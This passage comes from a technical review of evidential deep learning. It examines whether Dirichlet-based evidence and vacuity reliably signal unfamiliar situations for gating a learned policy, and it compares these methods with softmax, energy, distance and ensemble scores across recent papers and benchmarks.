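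For a familiar example, the designer chooses a target strength and gives most of it to the correct class. With four actions as the classes, a strength of 100 and a share of 0.01 for each wrong action, the target is (97, 1, 1, 1). The wrong actions get small shares because a target with all its weight on one class is hard to optimise. For an unfamiliar example, the target is flat, (1, 1, 1, 1). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the targets and the network's outputs. The target strength was 1,000 for handwritten digits and house numbers and 100 for CIFAR-10.

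Gao and colleagues' survey of evidential learning distinguishes the two approaches by the role of the Dirichlet, which is a prior in Prior Networks and a posterior in evidential networks. A gate can use the Dirichlet's strength the same way in both.

Malinin and Gales needed unfamiliar examples for training. For digits, they generated distorted images with a simple statistical model. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar but show other kinds of object. The CIFAR-10 network then had an AUROC of 95.8% on CIFAR-100, 94.6% on each of two other photograph collections that it had not trained on, and 98.5% on house numbers. The signal therefore also worked on unfamiliar images from other sources. The network's error rate was 8.5%, slightly higher than the 8.0% of an ordinary network.

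Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) object in *Posterior Network* that unfamiliar data is by definition unlikely to be available for training, and that no finite set of examples can represent everything outside the training distribution. Nothing limits the Dirichlet parameters for an input unlike either training set, so their total can still be arbitrarily large. When Charpentier et al. trained a Prior Network on digits, with random noise as the unfamiliar data, it did not assign high uncertainty to regions away from the digits.

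In Huang's maze, a designer could train the network toward a flat target on images of obstacles. But a designer who foresaw the obstacles could also demonstrate how to handle them, and the signal that evidence is missing matters most in situations nobody foresaw.

### Computing evidence from density

Charpentier and colleagues replaced the freely chosen total with one tied to the training data. Their Posterior Network computes evidence in three steps:

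1. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network, turns the input into a short list of features, z.
2. For each class k, a second component estimates p(z | k), the density of that class's training examples at z. It uses a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its density computable.
3. The evidence for class k is N_k × p(z | k), where N_k is the number of training examples of that class. Adding 1 gives α_k.

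Suppose a policy with two moves is trained on 1,000 examples of each. At the well-travelled junction, both densities might be 0.05, which gives 50 units of evidence per move, α = (51, 51) and a vacuity of 0.02. At the unvisited junction, both might be 0.0001, which gives 0.1 units per move, α = (1.1, 1.1) and a vacuity of 0.91. The probabilities are even in both cases, as before, but the vacuities now differ because of where the training data lies.

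Each class's density integrates to one, so the evidence for class k integrates to N_k over the feature space. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. The network can raise evidence for a class in one region only by lowering it in another. A standard evidential network has no such constraint and could output high evidence everywhere.

The budget applies to features, though, and the encoder determines which features an input gets. An encoder trained to read signs in a corridor might give an obstacle the same features as bare floor, which would make the evidence high. Estimating the density of raw images would avoid this, but it takes a lot of computation and in some tests has failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Charpentier and colleagues therefore estimate density in a low-dimensional feature space trained for classification.

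The evidence also depends on how the encoder scales its features, so it is not literally a count. It is a number of examples multiplied by a density, which gives examples per unit of volume. If the encoder doubled every distance in a ten-dimensional space, the density and the evidence would fall by a factor of 1,024, with no change in the data. Charpentier and colleagues add a layer that standardises the features, mainly to make training more stable, and this should also limit such shifts.

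Training adjusts the encoder and the densities together, using the expected cross-entropy and a reward, weighted by 0.00001, for a more spread-out Dirichlet. The reported results depended little on that weight.

### Revisions from 2026

Three papers from 2026 derive an evidential loss from variational inference, which approximates a hard-to-compute Bayesian posterior with a distribution from a simpler family, here the Dirichlet. The loss has a term for fitting the labels and a penalty for moving away from the prior. Unlike Sensoy and colleagues' penalty, this one also applies to evidence for the correct class.

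*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) derives how much evidence such a loss produces. With the expected cross-entropy and a penalty of weight λ, the loss is lowest when the network gives exactly 1/λ units of evidence to the correct class and none to the others. For λ = 0.1 and four actions, every training example would get ten units and a vacuity of 4/14 = 0.29, whether it resembled a thousand other examples or none. The designer's choice of λ would set the total, and more data would not change it. The proof does not directly cover Sensoy and colleagues' final recipe, which uses squared error and leaves the correct class out of the penalty.

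Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, use the full penalty to address evidence that is too high. When nothing restrains evidence for the correct class, a network can reduce its loss by enlarging its internal features. An unfamiliar or noisy image that happens to produce large features then gets a lot of evidence too. Besides the full penalty, they replace the last layer with

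e_k = softplus(γ × (cos(h, r_k) − m)).

Here h is the feature vector, r_k is a learned prototype for class k, and γ and m are learned numbers. The cosine depends only on the direction of the features and cannot exceed 1, so the evidence has a maximum. With γ = 20 and m = 0.5, for example, the maximum is about 10, and an input whose features are at right angles to every prototype gets almost no evidence.

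With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, accuracy was 92.3%, against 82.0% for a standard evidential network, and the AUROC for house numbers was 93.6%, against 80.4%. Both figures fell by at least ten points when Tang and colleagues removed either the full penalty or the new layer, so both components seem to matter. The gain over other recent methods varied. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 87.6%, against 87.4% for Chen and colleagues' method with a relaxed prior.

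The contrast was greater with medical images. A standard evidential network trained on pictures of blood cells had an AUROC of 15% for scans of abdominal organs. This is far below chance and means the network usually assigned more evidence to the scans than to the blood cells. The revised method reached 77%.

The full penalty also raises vacuity on familiar inputs. Suppose there are four classes, all the evidence is for the correct one, and the penalty weight is 0.5, the value Tang and colleagues give for CIFAR-10. Their loss is then lowest at about one unit of evidence, where vacuity is 0.8. In their driving test, vacuity averaged 0.41 on ordinary scenes and 0.58 on scenes with artificial rain or fog. A car that stopped whenever vacuity exceeded 0.2 would stop much of the time in good weather.

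Tang and colleagues also present a proof that α = e + 1 is the best choice of prior. Their bound on the error for new data gets tighter as the prior shrinks, but they assume that no class's prior parameter can be below 1, so the proof shows only that 1 is the best of the values they allow. It does not count against R-EDL's value of 0.1, which the assumption rules out.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, let the prior weight depend on the evidence. If E is the total evidence, the prior weight is

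W = (K + C × K × E)/(1 + K × E).

The prior weight equals K when there is no evidence, which keeps the prior flat, and approaches the constant C as evidence grows. This follows the dynamic weight proposed in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*. In the earlier example with 100 classes and 100 units of evidence for one of them, the standard prior gave that class a probability of about 0.5. With C = 2, the prior weight falls from 100 to about 2, and the probability rises to 0.98.

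They also use the full penalty, but its weight increases with the Dirichlet strengths accumulated over training instead of stopping at 1 after ten epochs. If Carlotti and colleagues' result also holds for this variable prior, longer training should make the network report less evidence, and a designer would have to reset the threshold whenever the training length changes.

On CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy was 90.2%, almost the same as R-EDL's 90.1%. Liu and colleagues used vacuity for detection and measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, another ranking score. For house numbers, the new method scored 92.6 out of 100, compared with 85.0 for R-EDL, but for CIFAR-100 it scored 85.4, compared with 87.7. The standard deviations were 6.0 and 5.1 for the new method and 1.2 and 0.3 for R-EDL, so the improvement on house numbers is uncertain and the new method's results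 seem to depend more on the training run.

Because of this result, Carlotti and colleagues took the total out of the evidential loss. In their method, the evidence for class k is n × p(x) × P(k | x), where n is the number of training examples, p(x) is the density of the data at input x, and P(k | x) is an ordinary classifier's probability. The total is larger in regions with many examples, and it grows with the dataset. The method resembles a Posterior Network, but it needs only one density for all classes, and the designer can train the classifier and the density estimator separately. The classifier does not have to be a neural network.

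On CIFAR-10, the method had an accuracy of 95.0% and an AUROC of 96.6% for house numbers. In the same comparison, a Posterior Network reached 81.7% and 77.6%, and a standard evidential network reached 75.4% and 75.2%. The standard network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points over four runs, whereas Tang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 82.0% for it, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Differences this large make it risky to compare the new methods across papers.

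Carlotti and colleagues define the density over inputs, but for CIFAR-10 they estimated it from 640 features of the trained classifier, so the method also depends on unfamiliar inputs having unfamiliar features. It did less well on astronomical spectra, where the network had learned to separate galaxies from quasars and the unfamiliar inputs were stars. Its AUROC was 68%, against 74% for an ensemble. Carlotti and colleagues think this task was difficult because the spectra are similar and because the training set was small, which makes density hard to estimate.

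They also removed each component in turn. Without the density estimate, the AUROC for house numbers was 50%, which is chance. With the density estimate but no classifier, it was 96.9%, the same as the full method in that test. All the information about familiarity came from the density estimate, which a designer could equally well attach to a policy with an ordinary softmax output.

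## Does low reported evidence mean that the situation is unfamiliar?

A gate on vacuity makes sense if the network outputs little evidence in situations that resemble few demonstrations and a lot in situations that resemble many. The standard evidential losses do not train it to do this. Some favour unlimited evidence everywhere, one does not depend on the total evidence, and others set the total to a number the designer chose.

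### What one label can teach

The loss for a demonstration depends only on its label and the network's output, so it cannot reflect how many similar demonstrations exist.

When the first action is correct, the expected squared error is 0.115 for Dirichlet parameters (9, 1, 1, 1) and 0.087 for (90, 10, 10, 10). The error of the mean contributes 0.083 in both cases, so the whole drop comes from the spread term, which shrinks from 0.032 to 0.003. As the parameters grow in the same ratio, the loss approaches 0.083. Training can therefore raise the evidence more than tenfold without any new data.

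The general reason is Jensen's inequality. Let ℓ(p, y) be the loss of a probability vector p when the label is y. The expected squared error and the expected cross-entropy both average ℓ over vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. Both are also convex in p, which means that the loss halfway between two vectors is never higher than the average of their two losses. Jensen's inequality extends this from two vectors to any distribution:

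ℓ(mean of p, y) ≤ mean of ℓ(p, y).

The left-hand side is the loss of a network that is completely certain of the mean, and the right-hand side is the loss of one that spreads its belief around that mean. The inequality holds for every label, so it also holds for any mixture of labels. Without a penalty, the best output for any given mean therefore puts all belief on that mean, which a Dirichlet can do only with infinite evidence.

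Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) turned this into a formal objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. They require a loss to make the learner's uncertainty fall, on average, as examples accumulate, and to make all belief settle on the true probabilities with unlimited data. Their main example is a coin. If it lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the averaged loss is lowest when the learner is certain that the probability of heads is exactly 0.7. The best output is the same after 70,000 heads in 100,000 tosses. They prove that no convex loss averaged in this way meets the first requirement, because the uncertainty is zero from the start.

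Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. To learn a distribution over probability vectors in the usual way, a network would need a sample of such vectors. No such sample can exist, because each situation has only one true probability vector, and the labels are drawn according to it.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extended the result to flexible networks with many different inputs. They checked it by training 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, each from different starting weights. After 15,000 passes through the data, the average parameters were still growing.

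### A loss that ignores the total

The marginal likelihood loss behaves differently. It equals −log m_c for correct class c, so it depends only on the mean and is the same for (9, 1, 1, 1) as for any other output with that mean. In the standard form no parameter can be below 1, so (9, 1, 1, 1) has the least evidence of these outputs, at 8 units. Any total evidence from 8 units upwards fits the data equally well, and the vacuity can be anything from one third down to almost zero.

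Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable because no amount of this kind of data can determine it. Jürgens and colleagues proved that this holds for Dirichlet outputs in general. When they trained repeatedly on one dataset with this type of loss, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely between runs.

The averaged losses have nearly the same problem when evidence is large. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, show that, for smooth losses, the gap between averaging the loss and computing it at the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1). In the example above, the gap is 0.032 at a strength S of 12 and 0.003 at a strength of 120. At higher strengths, more evidence still lowers the loss, but only very slightly, so the final total evidence probably depends a lot on the learning rate and on when training stops.

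### How the penalty weight sets the answer

A penalty for moving away from the flat Dirichlet stops the evidence from growing without limit. With the expected cross-entropy, we can work out exactly where it stops. Let q be the network's distribution over probability vectors and λ the weight of the penalty. The loss for an example with label c is

mean of −log p_c under q + λ × KL(q ‖ flat).

Up to a constant, this equals λ times the divergence of q from the flat density multiplied by p_c^(1/λ). Bayes' rule multiplies the density by p_c for every observation of c, so the optimal q is the posterior of someone who saw the label 1/λ times. If the labels vary at a given input, the exponents average out, and the optimum is

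α_k = 1 + η_k/λ,

where η_k is the true probability of action k at that input. The evidence follows the true probabilities, and its total is 1/λ.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved this for a wide class of methods in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*. The class includes Posterior Networks and a later version of Prior Networks, which share the same objective despite their different motivations. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum at every input. Carlotti and colleagues' result for examples with a single correct class is a special case of the theorem.

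The choice of λ affects the action probabilities as well as the evidence. If experts always turn left at a junction with two exits, the optimal output is (11, 1) for λ = 0.1, which gives left a probability of 0.92. For λ = 1, the optimal output is (2, 1), and the probability of left is only 0.67.

Sensoy and colleagues' original penalty leaves out the evidence for the correct class, so it does not limit the evidence for left where experts always turn left. Where they turn left and right equally often, it penalises the evidence for the direction not taken in each example. With the squared error and the penalty at full weight, the loss is lowest when the Dirichlet parameters are about (1.12, 1.12). This gives only 0.24 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.89, even if experts have passed the junction a thousand times. Low evidence here would mean that the experts disagree, and a gate would stop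 the robot at a junction where both ways are fine.

For three junctions with two exits, each treated separately, the table shows the evidence total at which each loss is lowest. The last row shows the total that a count would give.

| Training loss | 1,000 passes, always left | 1,000 passes, half left | 20 passes, always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood, no penalty | unlimited | any amount | unlimited |
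| Expected squared error or cross-entropy, no penalty | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| Expected cross-entropy, full penalty with λ = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected squared error, original penalty | unlimited | 0.24 | unlimited |
| Counting by Bayes' rule | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

None of the four losses distinguishes 20 passes from 1,000. Real networks stop short of the optimum and share weights between junctions, so their totals will differ from these, but none of the losses pushes those totals towards the number of passes.

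Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training evidential networks on samples of increasing size. Accuracy on held-out data rose with the sample size, while the average mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, though aleatoric uncertainty should be a fixed property of the data.

An earlier simulation by Bengs and colleagues seems to contradict this, because uncertainty fell as the data grew. They computed the best distribution over a coin's probability of heads for different numbers of tosses, using the squared error and a penalty. With λ = 1 and a fair coin, the distribution's entropy fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. A uniform distribution would have 9.97 bits.

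The difference seems to come from how often the penalty applies. In Bengs and colleagues' formula, it applies once per toss, which would keep the entropy close to 9.97 bits regardless of the number of tosses. Their published values fit a penalty that applies once to the whole dataset. The optimum is then approximately a bell curve with standard deviation √(λ/2N) after N tosses. For 100,000 tosses and λ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.0022, which corresponds to an entropy of 3.2 bits. Most of their other values for at least 100 tosses and λ between 0.1 and 10 also match.

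Bayesian inference applies the prior once, and each new observation then reduces its influence. Evidential training applies the prior again with every example, as a penalty weighted by λ, so the data term and the penalty grow together and the number of examples cancels out. Bengs and colleagues consider lowering λ as the dataset grows, but object that the designer would then control the uncertainty from outside. A policy would also need a different λ for every situation, because some junctions appear in many more demonstrations than others.

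Bengs and colleagues also state, in two theorems about the penalty, that a large λ violates their second requirement and a small one violates the first. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a single point to be zero, when it is minus infinity. Correcting this error invalidates the theorem about small λ. It strengthens the one about large λ, because any fixed λ above zero leaves some uncertainty even with unlimited data.

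Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential outputs with a direct measure of how much a prediction depends on the training data. They drew 100 training sets of the same size, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied at each input. An accurate evidential network should show the same spread. In their test, the input was a single number and the label was 0 or 1. Without a penalty, the averaged loss gave almost no spread. With a penalty of weight 0.01, the spread was wider but still far from that of the ordinary networks, especially where there was no training data. Other weights between 0 and 0.5 did not bring it much closer.

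Their theorem on penalties is weaker than the simulation. It proves that for any source of data, some λ and some input give a wrong output, which leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could be right. Shen and colleagues' formula makes that unlikely for the losses it covers, because it gives every input the same total, so no λ can match situations with different amounts of data.

### When a pull towards zero can recover a count

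*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a penalty can make evidence track experience. A world model is a network that predicts how an agent's actions will affect its surroundings. The paper's version, the Lucid World Model, outputs evidence for each possible outcome of an action in a given scene.

One standard of comparison is a hypothetical table with a separate entry for every pair of scene and action, updated by Bayes' rule. If W is the prior weight and the agent has tried a pair N times, the vacuity is W/(W + N). It is 1 for a pair the agent has never tried, even if the scene and the action are each familiar.

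Fitting a network to the data cannot reproduce the vacuity that counting gives, because the fit depends only on the mean probabilities. In the paper's worked example, there are three possible outcomes, W = 2, and the agent has tried a pair eight times, with outcome counts of 6, 2 and 0. Counting gives a vacuity of 0.2 and mean probabilities of about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Outputs with 8, 18 and 198 units of evidence can all have this mean, so they fit the data equally well. Any vacuity between 0 and 0.2 is consistent with the same fit.

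Wen and colleagues then add a penalty that pulls the evidence for each pair towards zero. The loss for a pair is

N × KL(q ‖ m) + β × KL(Dirichlet ‖ prior),

where m is the mean prediction, q is the target it should match, and β is the penalty weight. The fit counts once per trial and the penalty once per pair, as in Bayesian inference. Among outputs with the same mean, the penalty favours the one with the least evidence, which in the example is the true count of 8. The penalty also shifts the mean slightly, so for β = 0.1 the vacuity settles at about 0.24 instead of 0.2. For a pair with no trials, only the penalty remains and the vacuity is 1.

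This works in the example because one outcome never occurred. Its probability of 0.07 comes entirely from the prior, so it shows how much of the prediction comes from the prior. If the eight trials had produced counts of 4, 2 and 2, the smallest probability in the target would be 0.27. The theorem would then put the vacuity at 0.8 or more, although there are still eight trials and the table would give 0.2. In general, the optimal vacuity is the number of outcomes times the smallest predicted probability.

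Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to overstate uncertainty when every outcome has occurred. This may matter little for their world model, since most versions divide each part of the predicted state into 32 classes, and many of those classes will never occur in a given situation. It matters more for a policy with few actions. If experts split evenly at a junction with two exits, the optimal vacuity is 1 after any number of passes.

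The proof also assumes that each pair has its own evidence, that the target is fixed and gives every outcome some probability, and that the penalty applies to every pair, including those the agent never tried. In the real model, pairs share weights, and the target comes partly from the network itself. The penalty can reach untried pairs through the shared weights, but Wen and colleagues support this step only with an informal argument and experiments.

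One of those experiments follows a single training run on a simulated running cheetah. Between 48,000 and 180,000 steps of experience, vacuity for one-step-ahead predictions fell from 0.19 to 0.09, and the prediction error fell about 25-fold. This is the desired pattern, but the model had both more data and more training at each checkpoint, so the run cannot show which lowered the vacuity. Training separate models to completion on datasets of different sizes, as Shen and colleagues did, would distinguish the two effects.

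### Replies to the objection

Liu and colleagues defend the Bayesian reading of evidence by treating it as imaginary observations in a tempered posterior, a version of Bayes' rule in which each observation can count for more or less than one. The derivation above supports this reading, with each label counting 1/λ times. However, the result is a posterior after one label, and does not measure how many similar examples the network has seen. Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty need not vanish with unlimited data. They describe it as uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given set of weights, which leaves out uncertainty about the weights themselves.

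A more practical reply is that a gate only needs unfamiliar situations to have higher vacuity than familiar ones, and a threshold between them, so it can work without a count. Jürgens and colleagues agree that a relative score is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, and think this probably explains why evidential networks often detect them well.

An existing detection method trains a classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated logits is large for familiar inputs and small for examples labelled as unfamiliar. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential training with such examples does nearly the same to the Dirichlet strength. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raises the target from 10 to 10,000 units of evidence per input. This improvement is hard to explain if evidence is a count, but it makes sense if a high total is simply a label for "familiar".

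That reply is enough to justify trying vacuity as a signal if the designer sets the threshold by experiment. It does not help with situations that appear only a few times in the training data, where a policy may also be unreliable, because the loss gives them the same label as common ones. The original penalty can also still cause confusion between unfamiliar and ambiguous situations.

Low reported evidence is a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar situation when a method computes evidence by multiplying a density by the number of examples, but the loss can still distort the result. Posterior Networks train their encoder and density estimate with a penalty weight of 0.00001, so by Shen and colleagues' formula the loss is lowest when every training input has 100,000 units of evidence. The encoder can approach that target by packing the training examples closer together, which raises their density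 without adding data. Carlotti and colleagues avoid this by training the density estimate separately from the classifier. Shen and colleagues also found that density models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

Another remedy is to give the network a target that does depend on the data. Shen and colleagues train several classifiers on different random subsets of the training set, then train a single Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. If the classifiers give turning left probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at a junction, the Dirichlet network should output little evidence, and if they all give about 0.5, it should output a lot. The classifiers' predictions agree more closely with more data, and in the tests the network's uncertainty did fall as the dataset grew. This method requires training all the classifiers, but the robot has to run only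 the final network.

### Inputs that the training data never covered

Even if a network counted the evidence perfectly on its training data, the evidence it reports could still be wrong for unrecorded inputs, which matter most. The loss constrains the evidence for those inputs no more than it constrains the actions. Two networks can give identical outputs for every recorded input, and so have the same loss, while one outputs (1, 1, 1, 1) for an unrecorded obstacle and the other outputs (90, 10, 10, 10). Shen and colleagues' remedy has the same problem if the final network learns the classifiers' spread only at training inputs. The classifiers may disagree strongly about an unrecorded obstacle, but training doesn't require the final network to match that disagreement.

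A network can easily report more evidence for an unfamiliar input than for any input in its training data. Suppose a sensor reads between 0 and 1 in training, and the network learns to output evidence for turning left equal to 20 times the reading. If the sensor fails and reads 50, the network outputs 1,000 units of evidence. With four actions, vacuity is then 0.004, far lower than for any reading in training.

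Other uncertainty methods have the same difficulty. In a toy example in Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, four methods without evidential outputs predicted a curve from noisy points. Their error bars were about right within the range of the training data, but all four methods lost their calibration when the test included points outside it. Haußmann and colleagues conclude that modelling assumptions largely determine the uncertainty where data is scarce. In a Gaussian process, one of the four methods, the designer makes these assumptions explicit by choosing a function that defines how similar any two inputs are. In a neural network, they are implicit in the architecture and the training procedure.

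Huang's maze is an extreme case, because the obstacle appeared in an input channel that had never carried a signal. If a channel is always zero in training, the weights connecting it to the network get zero gradient and keep their random starting values. If the optimiser shrinks unused weights, these weights shrink towards zero, and the network responds to an obstacle much as it does to bare floor. An evidential network might still output little evidence when the obstacle appears, but its training loss would not have caused this.

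## Do Dirichlet outputs detect unfamiliar inputs better than scores from softmax networks?

A designer who wants a warning signal can keep the softmax layer and compute a score from the same network. Some of these scores require almost no extra computation. A Dirichlet output therefore has to outperform them, not just a policy with no warning signal.

### The rival scores

The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability. Entropy is similar but uses all the probabilities. Both measure unfamiliarity by low confidence, so they miss unfamiliar inputs on which the network is confident.

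The energy score uses the logits before softmax normalises them. For logits z₁ to z_K, the score is −T × log Σ exp(z_k/T), where T is a temperature, usually 1. Large logits give a low energy, and inputs with low energy are treated as familiar.

Distance scores use a network's features, the values in a hidden layer near the output. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new input's features to those of the k-th closest training example. A Mahalanobis score is the distance from the input's features to the nearest class average, measured with less weight on directions in which the training features vary a lot.

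Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, randomly switching off some of its units in each pass, and measures how much the predictions vary. A deep ensemble measures how much predictions differ across several networks trained from different random starting weights.

| Score | Extra training | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, entropy, energy | none | almost none |
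| Mahalanobis distance | one pass over the training data | one comparison per class |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | one pass, plus storage of all features | a search through the stored features |
| Monte Carlo dropout | dropout in the network | 20 to 100 passes |
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 10 networks | 5 to 10 passes |
| Dirichlet output | a different loss, usually with retraining | almost none |

The smaller numbers of passes and networks come from *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026), and the larger ones from *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single network and 25 hours to train an ensemble. A Dirichlet output therefore takes much less computation than an ensemble, but no less than entropy or energy.

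### A softmax network already has a strength

The energy score is a Dirichlet strength on a negative log scale. If we set α_k = exp(z_k/T), as Prior Networks do with T = 1, the strength S is Σ exp(z_k/T), and the energy is −T × log S. Stopping when the energy is above a threshold is therefore the same as stopping when S is below a corresponding threshold.

For example, with T = 1, the logits (2.2, 0, 0, 0) give parameters of about (9, 1, 1, 1) and an energy of −2.5. Adding 2.3 to every logit gives parameters of about (90, 10, 10, 10) and an energy of −4.8. The softmax probabilities are about (0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083) in both cases, so energy can distinguish outputs that softmax probabilities cannot.

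Hayta and colleagues formalize this correspondence as a theorem. They define a simplified evidential classifier as a network that converts its logits into positive Dirichlet parameters, divides them by their sum, and learns from a loss that depends only on the resulting probabilities. Softmax is the special case in which the conversion is the exponential and no 1 is added to the evidence. Without the added 1, K/S is not a proper vacuity, because it can exceed 1. For example, four logits of −1 give a K/S of 2.7.

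The theorem concerns the form of the output. It does not give the total strength a meaning, because cross-entropy does not depend on it. Hayta and colleagues therefore describe the strength as a separate degree of freedom.

In practice, the optimiser largely determines the strength. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, as Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, point out. Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the gradients add up to zero. It follows that plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, moves that sum towards zero. The logits of any input, familiar or not, then add up to roughly the same constant c. Since log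 p_k = z_k − log S when T = 1,

log S = (c − Σ log p_k)/K.

Under these conditions the strength is a function of the softmax probabilities, and the energy score adds no information to them. It can still rank inputs differently than the highest probability does, because it responds strongly to very small probabilities. Optimisers that scale each weight's update separately, such as Adam, do not keep the sum fixed, so the strength may vary more freely.

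### What the penalty does to vacuity

Hayta and colleagues trained variants of one network to recognise 30 spoken words, with five runs of each. They withheld the most uncertain predictions until accuracy on the remaining recordings reached a target. The table gives coverage, the percentage of recordings whose predictions they kept, at two accuracy targets, calculated from their averages. "Penalty" means the original penalty on evidence for wrong classes.

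| Network | Accuracy on all recordings | 99% target, entropy | 99% target, vacuity | 99.9% target, entropy | 99.9% target, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.2 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 62.1 |
| Softmax with penalty | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| Softmax with expected cross-entropy | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 87.8 | 50.9 |
| Evidential with penalty | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
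| Evidential without penalty | 96.7 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 47.2 |

At the 99% target, the choice hardly matters, except for an evidential network without the penalty. At 99.9%, the ordinary softmax network with entropy has the highest coverage. Averaging the loss over a Dirichlet, the distinctive step in evidential training, lowers the softmax network's coverage from 62.1% to 50.9% when scored by vacuity, although results for these two networks varied a lot between runs. Adding the penalty raises coverage to 80.4%.

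The evidential network with the penalty has the same coverage for entropy and vacuity, as expected if the penalty removes all evidence for the wrong classes. The output is then (1 + e, 1, …, 1), the highest probability is (1 + e)/(K + e), and the vacuity is K/(K + e). Both depend only on e, so they rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order. The penalty seems to make vacuity useful by making it follow the network's confidence, which a softmax network already provides. Such a score can't detect an unfamiliar input on which the network is confident.

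All of the recordings contained familiar words, so this experiment measured how well the scores find mistakes. Unfamiliar inputs need separate tests.

### Comparisons on unfamiliar images

Ray trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether various scores were higher for unfamiliar images, as did Hofman and colleagues. Hofman and colleagues also did this with ImageNet, where they divided the unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the training images, and far ones. The table shows AUROC, for which 50 is chance.

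| Method | Ray, CIFAR-10, average | Hofman, CIFAR-10, near | Hofman, CIFAR-10, far | Hofman, ImageNet, near | Hofman, ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 86.7 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Energy score | 88.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Density of features | – | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.3 | 83.8 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
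| Deep ensemble | 88.3 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Standard evidential network | 85.8 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior Network | – | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The standard evidential network scores lower than the ordinary softmax network in every column. On far images for CIFAR-10, the gap is no larger than the variation between runs, so the two are nearly tied. On ImageNet, the evidential network is clearly worse. A Posterior Network, which computes evidence from density, is only slightly better than chance on ImageNet.

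Hofman and colleagues also measured how accuracy rises as a network declines to answer its most uncertain cases, and summarised this as the area under the accuracy curve, which is at most 1. On ImageNet, the area was 0.935 for the ensemble, 0.927 for the softmax network, 0.907 for the evidential network and 0.879 for the Posterior Network. The area also depends on how accurate each network is before it declines any cases.

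The evidential network did worse on Ray's average, but it did better on images of pure noise, scoring 93.7 against 91.4 for the highest softmax probability. On photographs of unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100, which are probably closer to what a robot would meet, it scored 79.5 against 82.7. The energy score did better than both, with 94.8 on noise and 85.5 on CIFAR-100.

These benchmarks may underrate evidential learning, because both tested early versions of it. Ray's evidential network used ReLU, which Pandey and Yu showed can stop a network from learning, and it classified only 82.0% of familiar images correctly, against 87.1% for the softmax network. Hofman and colleagues used the squared-error loss on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but that loss did poorly even with 100 classes in Pandey and Yu's tests. Neither benchmark includes the 2026 revisions by Tang, Liu or Carlotti and their colleagues.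 Those papers report large gains over standard evidential networks, but the gains may matter little because standard evidential networks do worse than plain softmax.

Temperature scaling can also improve softmax scores with little extra computation. It divides all logits by one number, chosen on held-out data to make the probabilities more accurate. It raised the softmax network's AUROC on far images for ImageNet from 77.9 to 80.3, close to the ensemble's 82.0.

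### A Dirichlet fitted to an ensemble

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki obtain a Dirichlet without evidential training. They train 50 softmax networks and fit a Dirichlet to the networks' predictions for each input. If class k has an average probability of m_k and a variance of v_k across the networks, the strength implied by that class is

S = m_k(1 − m_k)/v_k − 1.

The method averages this estimate over the classes. If the networks give turning left an average probability of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the estimated strength from that class is about 12, the same as for Dirichlet parameters (9, 1, 1, 1). Strength here measures how closely the networks agree, which gives it a clearer origin than the strength output by a single evidential network.

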